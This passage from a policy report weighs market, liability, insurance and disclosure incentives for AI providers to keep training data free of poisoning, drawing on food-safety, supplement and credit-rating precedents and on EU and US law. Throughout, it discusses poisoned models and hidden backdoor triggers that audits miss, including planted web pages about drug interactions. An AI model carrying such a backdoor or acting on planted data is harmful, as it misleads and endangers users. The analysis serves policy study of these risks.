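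The dispute matters because the hospital figures were the best evidence that higher inspection scores meant cleaner kitchens rather than more generous inspectors. Generous inspectors are a real possibility. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) summarises research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a study of inspections in Los Angeles, warns that seemingly minor details of a grading scheme can lead regulators to serve the businesses they inspect.

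Even so, hygiene grades are an encouraging precedent for AI. Inspectors check precautions, such as food temperatures and clean surfaces, rather than testing whether a particular meal will make anyone ill. An honest AI provider can also offer evidence of its precautions. Diners also see the grade when choosing a restaurant. They can easily go elsewhere next time, but a chatbot user with months of saved conversations is much less free to switch.

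A grade for data handling would rest on weaker evidence than a restaurant hygiene grade. Health departments know which kitchen faults cause food poisoning, and an inspector can spot many of them in an hour. Researchers have not established how much each precaution lowers the chance of a poisoned model.

Before the grade cards, chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than independent ones because a chain has a reputation to protect. But branches run by franchisees were less clean than branches the chain owned, since a franchisee keeps the savings from poor cleaning while the whole chain shares the damage to its reputation. Companies that customise someone else's model and sell the result are similarly tempted to neglect the data they add.

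### Organic food

Organic farming shows that people will pay for a production process they can't detect. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that in 2010 organic products cost between 7 percent (spinach) and 82 percent (eggs) more in supermarkets than their conventional equivalents. Organic food makes up about 6 percent of American food sales. The integrity programme in the hypothetical examples earlier in this report would add half a percent to a $20 subscription.

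The organic premium depends on a legal definition. Since 2002, American farmers who use the national organic label have had to follow federal rules on matters such as pesticides and fertiliser. An accredited certifier, whom the farmer pays, inspects each farm every year. Certifiers must also test samples annually from at least 5 percent of the farms and businesses they certify. Much of the system relies on paperwork that tracks the crop from field to shop, as a provenance record would track a document into a training set.

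Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, and most of it was not. Animals ate much of the grain, so shoppers who bought organic meat and eggs had no way to notice the fraud. Constant's buyers kept paying the premium for seven years, which suggests that demand rewards a convincing label whether or not the claim behind it is true.

Many organic shoppers also expect the food to be healthier or tastier, and they might pay a much smaller premium if only farm workers and wildlife benefited. Much of the benefit from clean training data goes to people other than the subscriber, as in the earlier example of a sabotaged coding assistant.

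Two other differences weaken the precedent. A supermarket can sell organic and ordinary eggs side by side and let a minority pay extra for the organic ones, while an AI provider usually serves everyone with the same model. The main threat to organic standards is a dishonest seller, whereas even an honest AI provider with a truthful certificate can end up with a corrupt model.

### Infant milk after the melamine poisoning

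In China's milk scandal, as in data poisoning, someone upstream corrupted a raw material in a way meant to pass the buyer's checks. Dealers who collected milk from farms watered it down and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. Dairies estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the diluted milk appeared normal. By late 2008, about 300,000 infants had fallen ill, many with kidney stones, and six had died. Government inspectors found melamine in the products of 22 of the 109 companies that made infant formula.

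Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, had received complaints since late 2007 and confirmed the contamination in its own tests at the start of August 2008. The public did not learn of it until September. Sanlu was bankrupt by the end of the year, a far harsher punishment than any chatbot company has suffered. Parents had an unusually strong reason to act, and doctors could trace a specific illness to the product.

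The careful producers didn't benefit. In *Collective Reputation in Trade* (2022), Bai, Gazze and Wang estimated that export sales by contaminated Chinese dairy firms fell 84 percent relative to the industry's trend, while those by uncontaminated firms fell 64 percent. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms. In China, parents who could afford it turned to foreign brands. They bought so much formula in Hong Kong that in 2013 its government banned travellers from leaving with more than 1.8 kilograms, about two tins.

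Buyers therefore paid for safety, but they judged it by country of origin. Chinese dairies lacked the established trust that set the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* apart when its readers became worried about fakes. After a serious case of data poisoning, AI users could react as the milk buyers did and avoid all models from one country or of one type, including those with sound data. A provider that expects this has less reason to be careful, because a rival's failure would hurt it anyway.

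The comparison with milk fails on testing. A laboratory can detect melamine in milk at concentrations well below the limit of one milligram per kilogram that China later set for infant formula. One contaminated sample is enough to condemn a batch, and a set of clean samples is good evidence that the batch is safe. No equally decisive test exists for an AI model, because an auditor's questions are unlikely to include the trigger for a backdoor.

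The difference lies partly in what testers know to look for. Before 2008, routine checks missed melamine because nobody was looking for it. The laboratory test became decisive only once people knew which chemical to measure. Similarly, testing a model for a backdoor would take seconds if someone disclosed the trigger. But many dealers used the same cheap chemical, whereas each attacker can invent a new trigger.

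### Dietary supplements

The American supplement market is closer to today's AI market. Since 1994, manufacturers have been able to sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without first proving to the government that the products are safe or effective. Manufacturers must follow rules on production and labelling, but buyers mostly rely on the company's word.

Independent tests often find that supplement labels are unreliable. Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2023) measured the contents of 25 brands of gummies sold as melatonin, a sleep aid, and found that 22 were inaccurately labeled. One contained no detectable melatonin, and the others had between 74 and 347 percent of the amount on the label. Users would struggle to detect this themselves, because many things affect how well they sleep.

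Allegations of mislabeling have done little visible damage to sales of herbal supplements. In February 2015, New York's attorney general announced that only 21 percent of DNA tests on supplements from four large retailers had found the plant named on the label. The industry replied that processing can destroy a plant's DNA, so a failed test didn't prove that the ingredient was missing. Americans spent about 7.5 percent more on herbal supplements in 2015 than in 2014, according to the American Botanical Council, though sales might have grown faster without the announcement.

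AI providers can dispute unfavourable audits in the same way, as OpenAI did with the Demos study of Russian propaganda. A disputed audit gives customers who like the product a reason to keep using it.

Some supplement makers pay an independent organisation to check their products, then print its seal on the bottle. The option has existed for years and most brands do without it, which suggests that the seal wouldn't bring them enough extra customers to cover its cost. A seal for training data would probably be harder to sell, because outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data, whereas any competent laboratory can buy a bottle of supplements and check whether the seal is accurate.

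### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies sell judgements about how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers have paid for them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from before and after this change. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P made the switch, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

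The financial crisis exposed the consequences. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The failure was costly to buyers who had trusted the ratings.

Yet the three biggest agencies still issue about 95 percent of ratings in the United States. All three had made similar mistakes, so investors had no obviously better agency to turn to. Many funds and regulators also required ratings from recognised agencies. Investors angry with Moody's couldn't cancel a subscription, because borrowers paid for the ratings.

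The AI market shares some of these features. Advertisers and business customers pay for many of the chatbots that other people rely on, and a failure caused by widely shared web data could affect several providers at once. Any company that AI providers pay to certify their data would also face the rating agencies' conflict of interest. But credit ratings are easier to check than data certifications would be, because bonds eventually default or don't, and anyone can compare thousands of old ratings with the outcomes. Backdoors leave no such record, so investigators could not easily show that a certifier had been too generous.

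The agencies suffered little from lost business, but they eventually paid legal settlements. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

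## Making providers liable for harm

Legal settlements, rather than lost customers, penalized the credit rating agencies for their mistakes. Liability also protected buyers best in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets. The threat of paying damages might therefore make AI providers careful where consumer demand does not.

### Weighing the cost of care against damages

A provider that faces liability compares the cost of care with the damages it expects to pay. Expected damages are the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that victims can prove their claims and by the amount a court would award. Let h₀ be the yearly chance of serious harm without integrity work and h₁ the chance with it. Let p be the share of victims who can prove their claims, A the compensation due if all of them could, and C the yearly cost of the work. The work pays for itself when

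(h₀ − h₁) × p × A ≥ C.

Suppose a poisoned model gives bad medical advice that makes 5,000 people seriously ill, and fair compensation is $2 million each, or $10 billion in total. The invented $120 million programme from earlier would cut the yearly chance of this from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, that prevents $150 million of harm a year, so the programme is worth doing. Whether the provider will do it depends on how many victims can prove their claims.

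| Share of victims who can prove their claims | Damages the programme saves the provider per year | Result for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 million | Gains $30 million |
| 80% | $120 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $15 million | Loses $105 million |
| 1% | $1.5 million | Loses $118.5 million |

This condition doesn't depend on the provider's margin or the share of users who leave. A free user who falls ill costs the provider as much as a subscriber who falls ill, and so does a patient who never used the chatbot but whose doctor did.

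Losing customers still adds to the provider's incentive. If 1 percent of 100 million users left after such a failure, and each had paid $5 a month, the provider would lose about $500 million, using the earlier interest rate of 1 percent a month. The programme would save $7.5 million of that a year. If one victim in ten could prove a claim, liability would add $15 million a year, but the combined amount would still cover less than a fifth of the programme's cost.

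Courts could make up for the missing claims by raising the awards in successful ones. If one victim in ten wins, each award would have to be ten times the harm. American juries can add punitive damages, usually for serious misconduct, but European courts rarely award more than compensation.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm a defective product causes, no matter how careful the company was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would. A negligence standard rewards a provider for meeting an accepted level of care, but the industry has not yet agreed on one for training data.

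### Where liability breaks down

Governments can also set safety rules in advance and punish companies that break them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach with liability on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Two of these points favour liability for AI. Providers know their own data and filters far better than a regulator does, so officials could easily require the wrong precautions. Courts also act only when somebody claims to have been harmed, whereas inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike.

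The other two points count against liability. Victims might not sue because each loses only a little. If slanted shopping advice cost 50 million users $2 each, the total would be $100 million, but nobody would sue over $2. Class actions help only if a lawyer discovers the slant. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm, since a poisoned answer looks like an honest mistake, and the provider may have retired the model by the time anyone investigates.

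A company also can't pay out more than it has. If the developer in the example were worth $1 billion, it could lose at most $1 billion of the $10 billion in damages. The programme would then save it $15 million a year even if every victim could prove a claim. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Google is far from judgment-proof, but a start-up that adapts someone else's model for use in hospitals may be.

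Liability is likely to work best when a rich company's product visibly injures an identifiable person. A political slant in a model harms many people slightly, a backdoor is hard to trace, and sabotaged software in banks or power grids could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that regulation also falls short, because regulators misjudge risks, and that using both generally works better than relying on one.

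### The European Union's new directive

The EU is about to make it easier to hold companies liable for defective products. Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 but keeps their principle of strict liability. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

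Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The directive counts it as one, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It also covers free products if a business supplies them. A chatbot released before the directive applies stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it, which can happen through a software update.

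Anyone who suffers harm can claim, including people who never used the product. A company that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component is liable too. Victims can claim the full amount from either, so someone harmed by a shop's chatbot doesn't have to work out which company built the model inside it. Software shared freely outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

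The directive covers only some kinds of damage.

| Harm from a poisoned model | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property with at least some private use | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted private files | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted files that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Money lost without any injury or damage, for example through bad investment advice | No |
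| Breaches of privacy or discrimination | No |
| A company's own losses | No |

These limits exclude much of the harm in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a sabotaged coding assistant, where most victims are organisations. Businesses would have to rely on their contracts or other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but the directive does not make it refund money the agent loses.

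The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. This would be very hard to prove about an AI model without help, and the directive helps in three ways. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. It must also presume a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Finally, if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such technology. The company can contest each of these presumptions.

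A provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who poisoned its data, because a company owes the full amount even if a defect and somebody else's act together caused the damage. The directive's example is a criminal who exploits a security weakness. A poisoner creates the defect instead of exploiting an existing one, but that should not help the provider, because a strictly liable manufacturer is responsible for defects in its materials regardless of who put them there.

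A provider's best defence would be to prove that the most advanced knowledge available at the time was not enough to discover the defect. This would free it from liability, although countries may remove the defence for certain products. The defence therefore covers a backdoor that an attacker has hidden well, but it is weaker for a poisoned page that a standard filter would have caught. A provider that never looked for defects cannot rely on its own ignorance. It is unclear how judges would treat a backdoor that an expensive scan might have revealed.

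### National laws and the rest of the European debate

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December to pass them. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the law was officially published on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

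If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, its residents generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. Its courts would have to interpret the old national law as closely to the directive as the old law's wording allows. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, advises Austrian developers to act as if the new rules already applied, since the directive leaves Austria little room to change them.

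A second directive would have eased the burden of proof in claims that depend on a company's fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Recent incidents involving AI agents have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president were divided over new liability rules.

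### Lawsuits over chatbot answers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so victims rely mainly on state product liability and negligence law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against the company in one week of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, with examples including dangerous medical advice. Four of the five private suits come from a legal group that had already filed a dozen against OpenAI, many of which a California court is handling together. The fifth is a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

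Two private lawsuits resemble the case of a model that gives harmful medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). As Law360 describes them, both complaints concern the advice itself, not its origin in the training data.

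Such claimants have to show that a chatbot is a product, not just a source of words. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, to proceed over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

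Companies also argue that they had no duty to prevent the harm. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Free speech is another defence, but a widow argues in a suit over the same shooting that it does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A provider whose data somebody else had poisoned might also argue that it could not have known, but this would help only under negligence, where what the company could have known matters.

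Defamation suits have produced clearer rulings. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's claim that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement, partly because the chatbot warned users that it could be wrong. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google to proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault.

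Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, citing the chatbot's own statements as evidence. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the theory as a way to prove actual malice, meaning that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. American public figures must prove this to win a defamation case. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence because the chatbot can make it up. Google's internal records would be much better evidence, and the ruling brings Starbuck closer to seeing them.

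### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 of a 1996 American law protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why social networks usually aren't liable for their users' posts. Whether it protects AI companies depends on who provides a chatbot's answer. A company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. The counterargument is that the model composes new sentences, and the law does not protect a service that helped create the content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

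Poisoning strengthens the company's argument somewhat, because an outsider did write the false claim. The argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page it has just fetched and names the source, and weaker when the chatbot learned the claim in training and restates it in its own words without attributing it to anyone.

In August 2026, a federal appeals court made Section 230 less valuable even where it applies, holding in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses it this protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that companies will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can appeal, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical. The case concerned users' posts, and many of the suits against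 OpenAI are in state courts, which have their own rules on appeals. But in federal courts in the western states, an AI company that invokes Section 230 and loses may now have to hand over internal documents before a higher court considers whether the law protects it.

Congress may also intervene. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse, mainly to prevent cyberattacks (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

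### German rulings on false AI answers

German courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible for their AI products' output. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. In 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had associated two local publishers with scams. Techdirt reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that did not appear in any of the pages it linked to. The court treated the summary as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

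Under the Munich reasoning, a company could not defend itself by arguing that somebody else wrote the falsehood. However, an injunction only stops the company from repeating a statement. If the company can comply by blocking one answer, the injunction gives it little reason to find out why the model produced that answer.

### One poisoned model under each set of rules

Suppose an attacker plants web pages claiming that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner, though the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. A developer trains a chatbot on the pages. One user in Munich and another in San Francisco ask it about the two drugs, take them together and nearly die.

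| Legal route | Who could sue | What the claimant must prove | Effect of the provider's data records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The patient | A defect, the injury and the link between them, with help from presumptions | Withholding them leads the court to presume a defect |
| US product liability | The patient | That the chatbot is a product, and that a defect in it caused the injury | A record of the planted pages could prove the defect |
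| US negligence | The patient | That the provider was careless and that this caused the injury | Evidence of careful work is the main defence |
| US consumer protection | Usually the state | That the provider's safety claims were misleading | They can support or contradict those claims |
| Defamation | Only a person or company that the answer falsely accuses | A false and damaging statement, plus some degree of fault for damages | They can show what the provider knew |

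In Munich, the provider would probably argue first that bad advice is not a defective product, because the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court decided that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for a health column that told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would reply that an AI system is software, that the advice came from running it, and that the directive holds manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour they make possible. The patient has the better argument, but judges could still see a written answer as information, in which case the directive would do little for victims of bad chatbot advice.

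If the patient wins that point, the cause of the wrong answer matters much less than it does to a customer choosing between chatbots. The patient has to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public may expect. An answer that recommends a well-known dangerous combination is good evidence of that, whether it came from poisoned data, a mistake or a guess. A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would not make it safe, but the court could reduce the award if the patient had carelessly ignored a specific warning to ask a pharmacist.

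In San Francisco, the patient could argue that the chatbot has a manufacturing defect, a claim that fits poisoned data unusually well. American law distinguishes a bad design from a manufacturing defect, in which a product departs from its maker's intended design, as when a bottle of juice contains glass. A company is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care. A model that learned from planted pages arguably departs from its intended design in the same way, but the patient would have to find the pages and show that they caused the answer. A negligence claim avoids the question of whether the chatbot is a product, but the patient would then have to show which precaution a reasonable developer would have taken.

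The records can help or hurt a provider in court, so it has mixed incentives to keep them. They can show that its filters matched the best available, which helps against a negligence claim and supports the European defence that nobody could have found the fault. They can also contain the poisoned document, or an engineer's warning that managers ignored. European courts can demand only evidence that the company has, so a provider that kept no list of its sources has little to hand over. It would struggle to rebut a presumption of defect, but some lawyers might prefer that to keeping a list. A legal duty to keep the records would prevent providers from lawfully making that choice.

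Liability may also lead a provider to reduce harm without fixing its training data. A separate program that checks answers about medicines against a drug database would prevent many injuries, whatever their cause, and would probably cost less than auditing trillions of words. But it would not remove a backdoor that affects answers on another subject.

### How insurers treat AI risk

With insurance, providers could pay a regular premium instead of facing uncertain court awards. An insurer that charged careful providers less would reward integrity work every year, even if no customer or victim noticed it. In the earlier example, if one victim in ten could prove a claim, the provider's expected payouts would be $20 million a year without the programme and $5 million with it. An insurer whose premiums matched expected payouts would therefore charge $15 million less a year with the programme.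 Insurance would make this incentive more regular but no larger, and charging every provider the same premium would remove it.

Many general insurers have responded by limiting their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. In July 2026 *Claims Journal* reported that insurers' interest in such exclusions was growing. Germany's new product liability law may leave businesses with risks that their existing policies don't cover, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers.

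AI is hard to insure partly because one model serves so many customers. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its yearly costs, but a poisoned model could injure thousands of people in the same month and trigger claims on many policies. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and there are hardly any for poisoned training data.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy would cover a chatbot that deteriorated, but it might not cover one that was already poisoned when it passed the assessment.

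The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a disaster. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3 percent of the $10 billion in the medical example. OpenAI would have to pay the rest itself, which at least leaves it with a reason to be careful.

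## Labels, disclosure rules and independent audits

A court can penalise a careless provider only after its model has hurt someone. Disclosure and certification could show customers which providers are careful before they choose one, as hygiene grades do for diners.

### Why careful sellers should disclose without a law

Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why sellers of good products should voluntarily disclose their quality. They assumed that a seller can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but cannot lie.

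Suppose AI providers have integrity scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers would pay one cent a month for each point. If no provider published its score, buyers would assume the average and pay 50 cents. Every provider above 50 would then gain by publishing, and one with 80 points would gain 30 cents. After they published, the silent providers would average 25 points, so those with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst provider had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and it lets buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

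Small changes to the assumptions stop the process early. If proof costs ten cents per user, providers scoring below 20 stay silent. Missing evidence stops it even earlier. If half of providers have no score because they never examined their data, any provider scoring below about 41 does better by staying silent and passing for one that never looked. AI providers often don't know whether their own data is sound, so buyers can't infer much from silence.

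The argument fails if buyers can't check the claims, because every provider would then claim 100 points and buyers would ignore them all. The market would again be like Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Claims about training data are close to uncheckable for buyers.

Disclosure is often incomplete even where claims are easy to check. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. All the low-fat dressings already carried a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers had not been treating a missing label as a sign of high fat content. Erlei and colleagues expect similar behaviour in AI, where companies can publicise favourable test results and under-report their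 products' limitations.

### How open AI developers are about their data

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, and the average score was 41.

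Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Twelve questions covered how a company acquired its data, including its main public, licensed and synthetic sources. Five more covered the data's properties, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether outsiders can access it.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
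| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a lower average overall score than the 58 recorded in 2024, but it kept only nine questions unchanged, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. A clearer sign is that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

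The pattern differs from what unravelling predicts. IBM's perfect scores on data show that disclosure is possible, yet OpenAI, with the largest chatbot audience, discloses almost nothing about its data and has not visibly suffered for it. Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the overall ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open.

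Releasing a model for anyone to download doesn't guarantee that its training data is fully disclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

A high score also doesn't mean that the data is clean, because the index gives points for naming sources even if somebody has poisoned them. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they prevent theft of their models, but those measures protect the companies' property and don't keep bad documents out of the training set.

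### The European training summary

Two laws now require some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content on a standard form. The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the duty up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

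The form is six pages long. A company identifies itself and the model, then describes its data by type of source: public datasets, private datasets, pages it crawled from the web, user data and synthetic data. For crawled pages, it must list the top tenth of the websites it used, by volume of content. The final part covers how the company respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

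In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five published summaries and assessed them on 242 measures of clarity, completeness and usefulness. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that four had passed and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model had failed. Apertus, a public Swiss model, scored highest. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, and the Commission could not yet penalise them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small public teams can fill in the form, the richest companies can too.

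### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it covers 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The law applies to free products, releases since 2022 and companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

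The law leaves developers room to be brief. It requires a "high-level" summary of training data but doesn't define the term, and it has no compliance mechanism, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. OpenAI's summary describes its data in broad groups, such as public material, partner data, contributions from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. PYMNTS found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings were both general and lacked details about particular datasets.

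xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law in late 2025. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, objecting to xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, and until it does, developers must still publish.

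Part of the dispute is about whether consumers need the information. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the summaries will "help consumers decide" between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI replies that the state earlier relied only on "consumer curiosity", which the company considers too weak a reason to compel speech (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). The evidence about users gives California limited support. Most users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their own conversations, so few are likely to have read a summary of its other training data.

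The ruling could affect laws outside California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad decision for xAI could nullify other disclosure laws, including ones not yet written. A compulsory integrity label would face the same First Amendment objection.

### Whether the summaries reveal tampering

Lawmakers designed these summaries mainly for people whose work or personal details may be in the data. Under the AI Act, they are meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. A customer worried about poisoned data would need different information.

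| Question | EU form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Main sources, including the largest websites | Sources or owners of the datasets, in summary |
| How did the developer filter it? | Only copyright refusals and illegal content | Whether and why it cleaned the data |
| Who could change the data? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Did the developer find planted material? | Not covered | Not covered |
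| Did outsiders test the safeguards? | Not covered | Not covered |

The list of websites could expose some kinds of slant. A journalist could find a sanctioned propaganda network's name on the European form if the network supplied a large share of the pages. But a few hundred planted documents would hardly ever put a small site among the largest tenth, and if the attacker used a large site, its name would not reveal the planted text. DeepSeek could truthfully have listed GitHub, the code-sharing site, as a source without knowing that Pliny the Liberator had planted text there.

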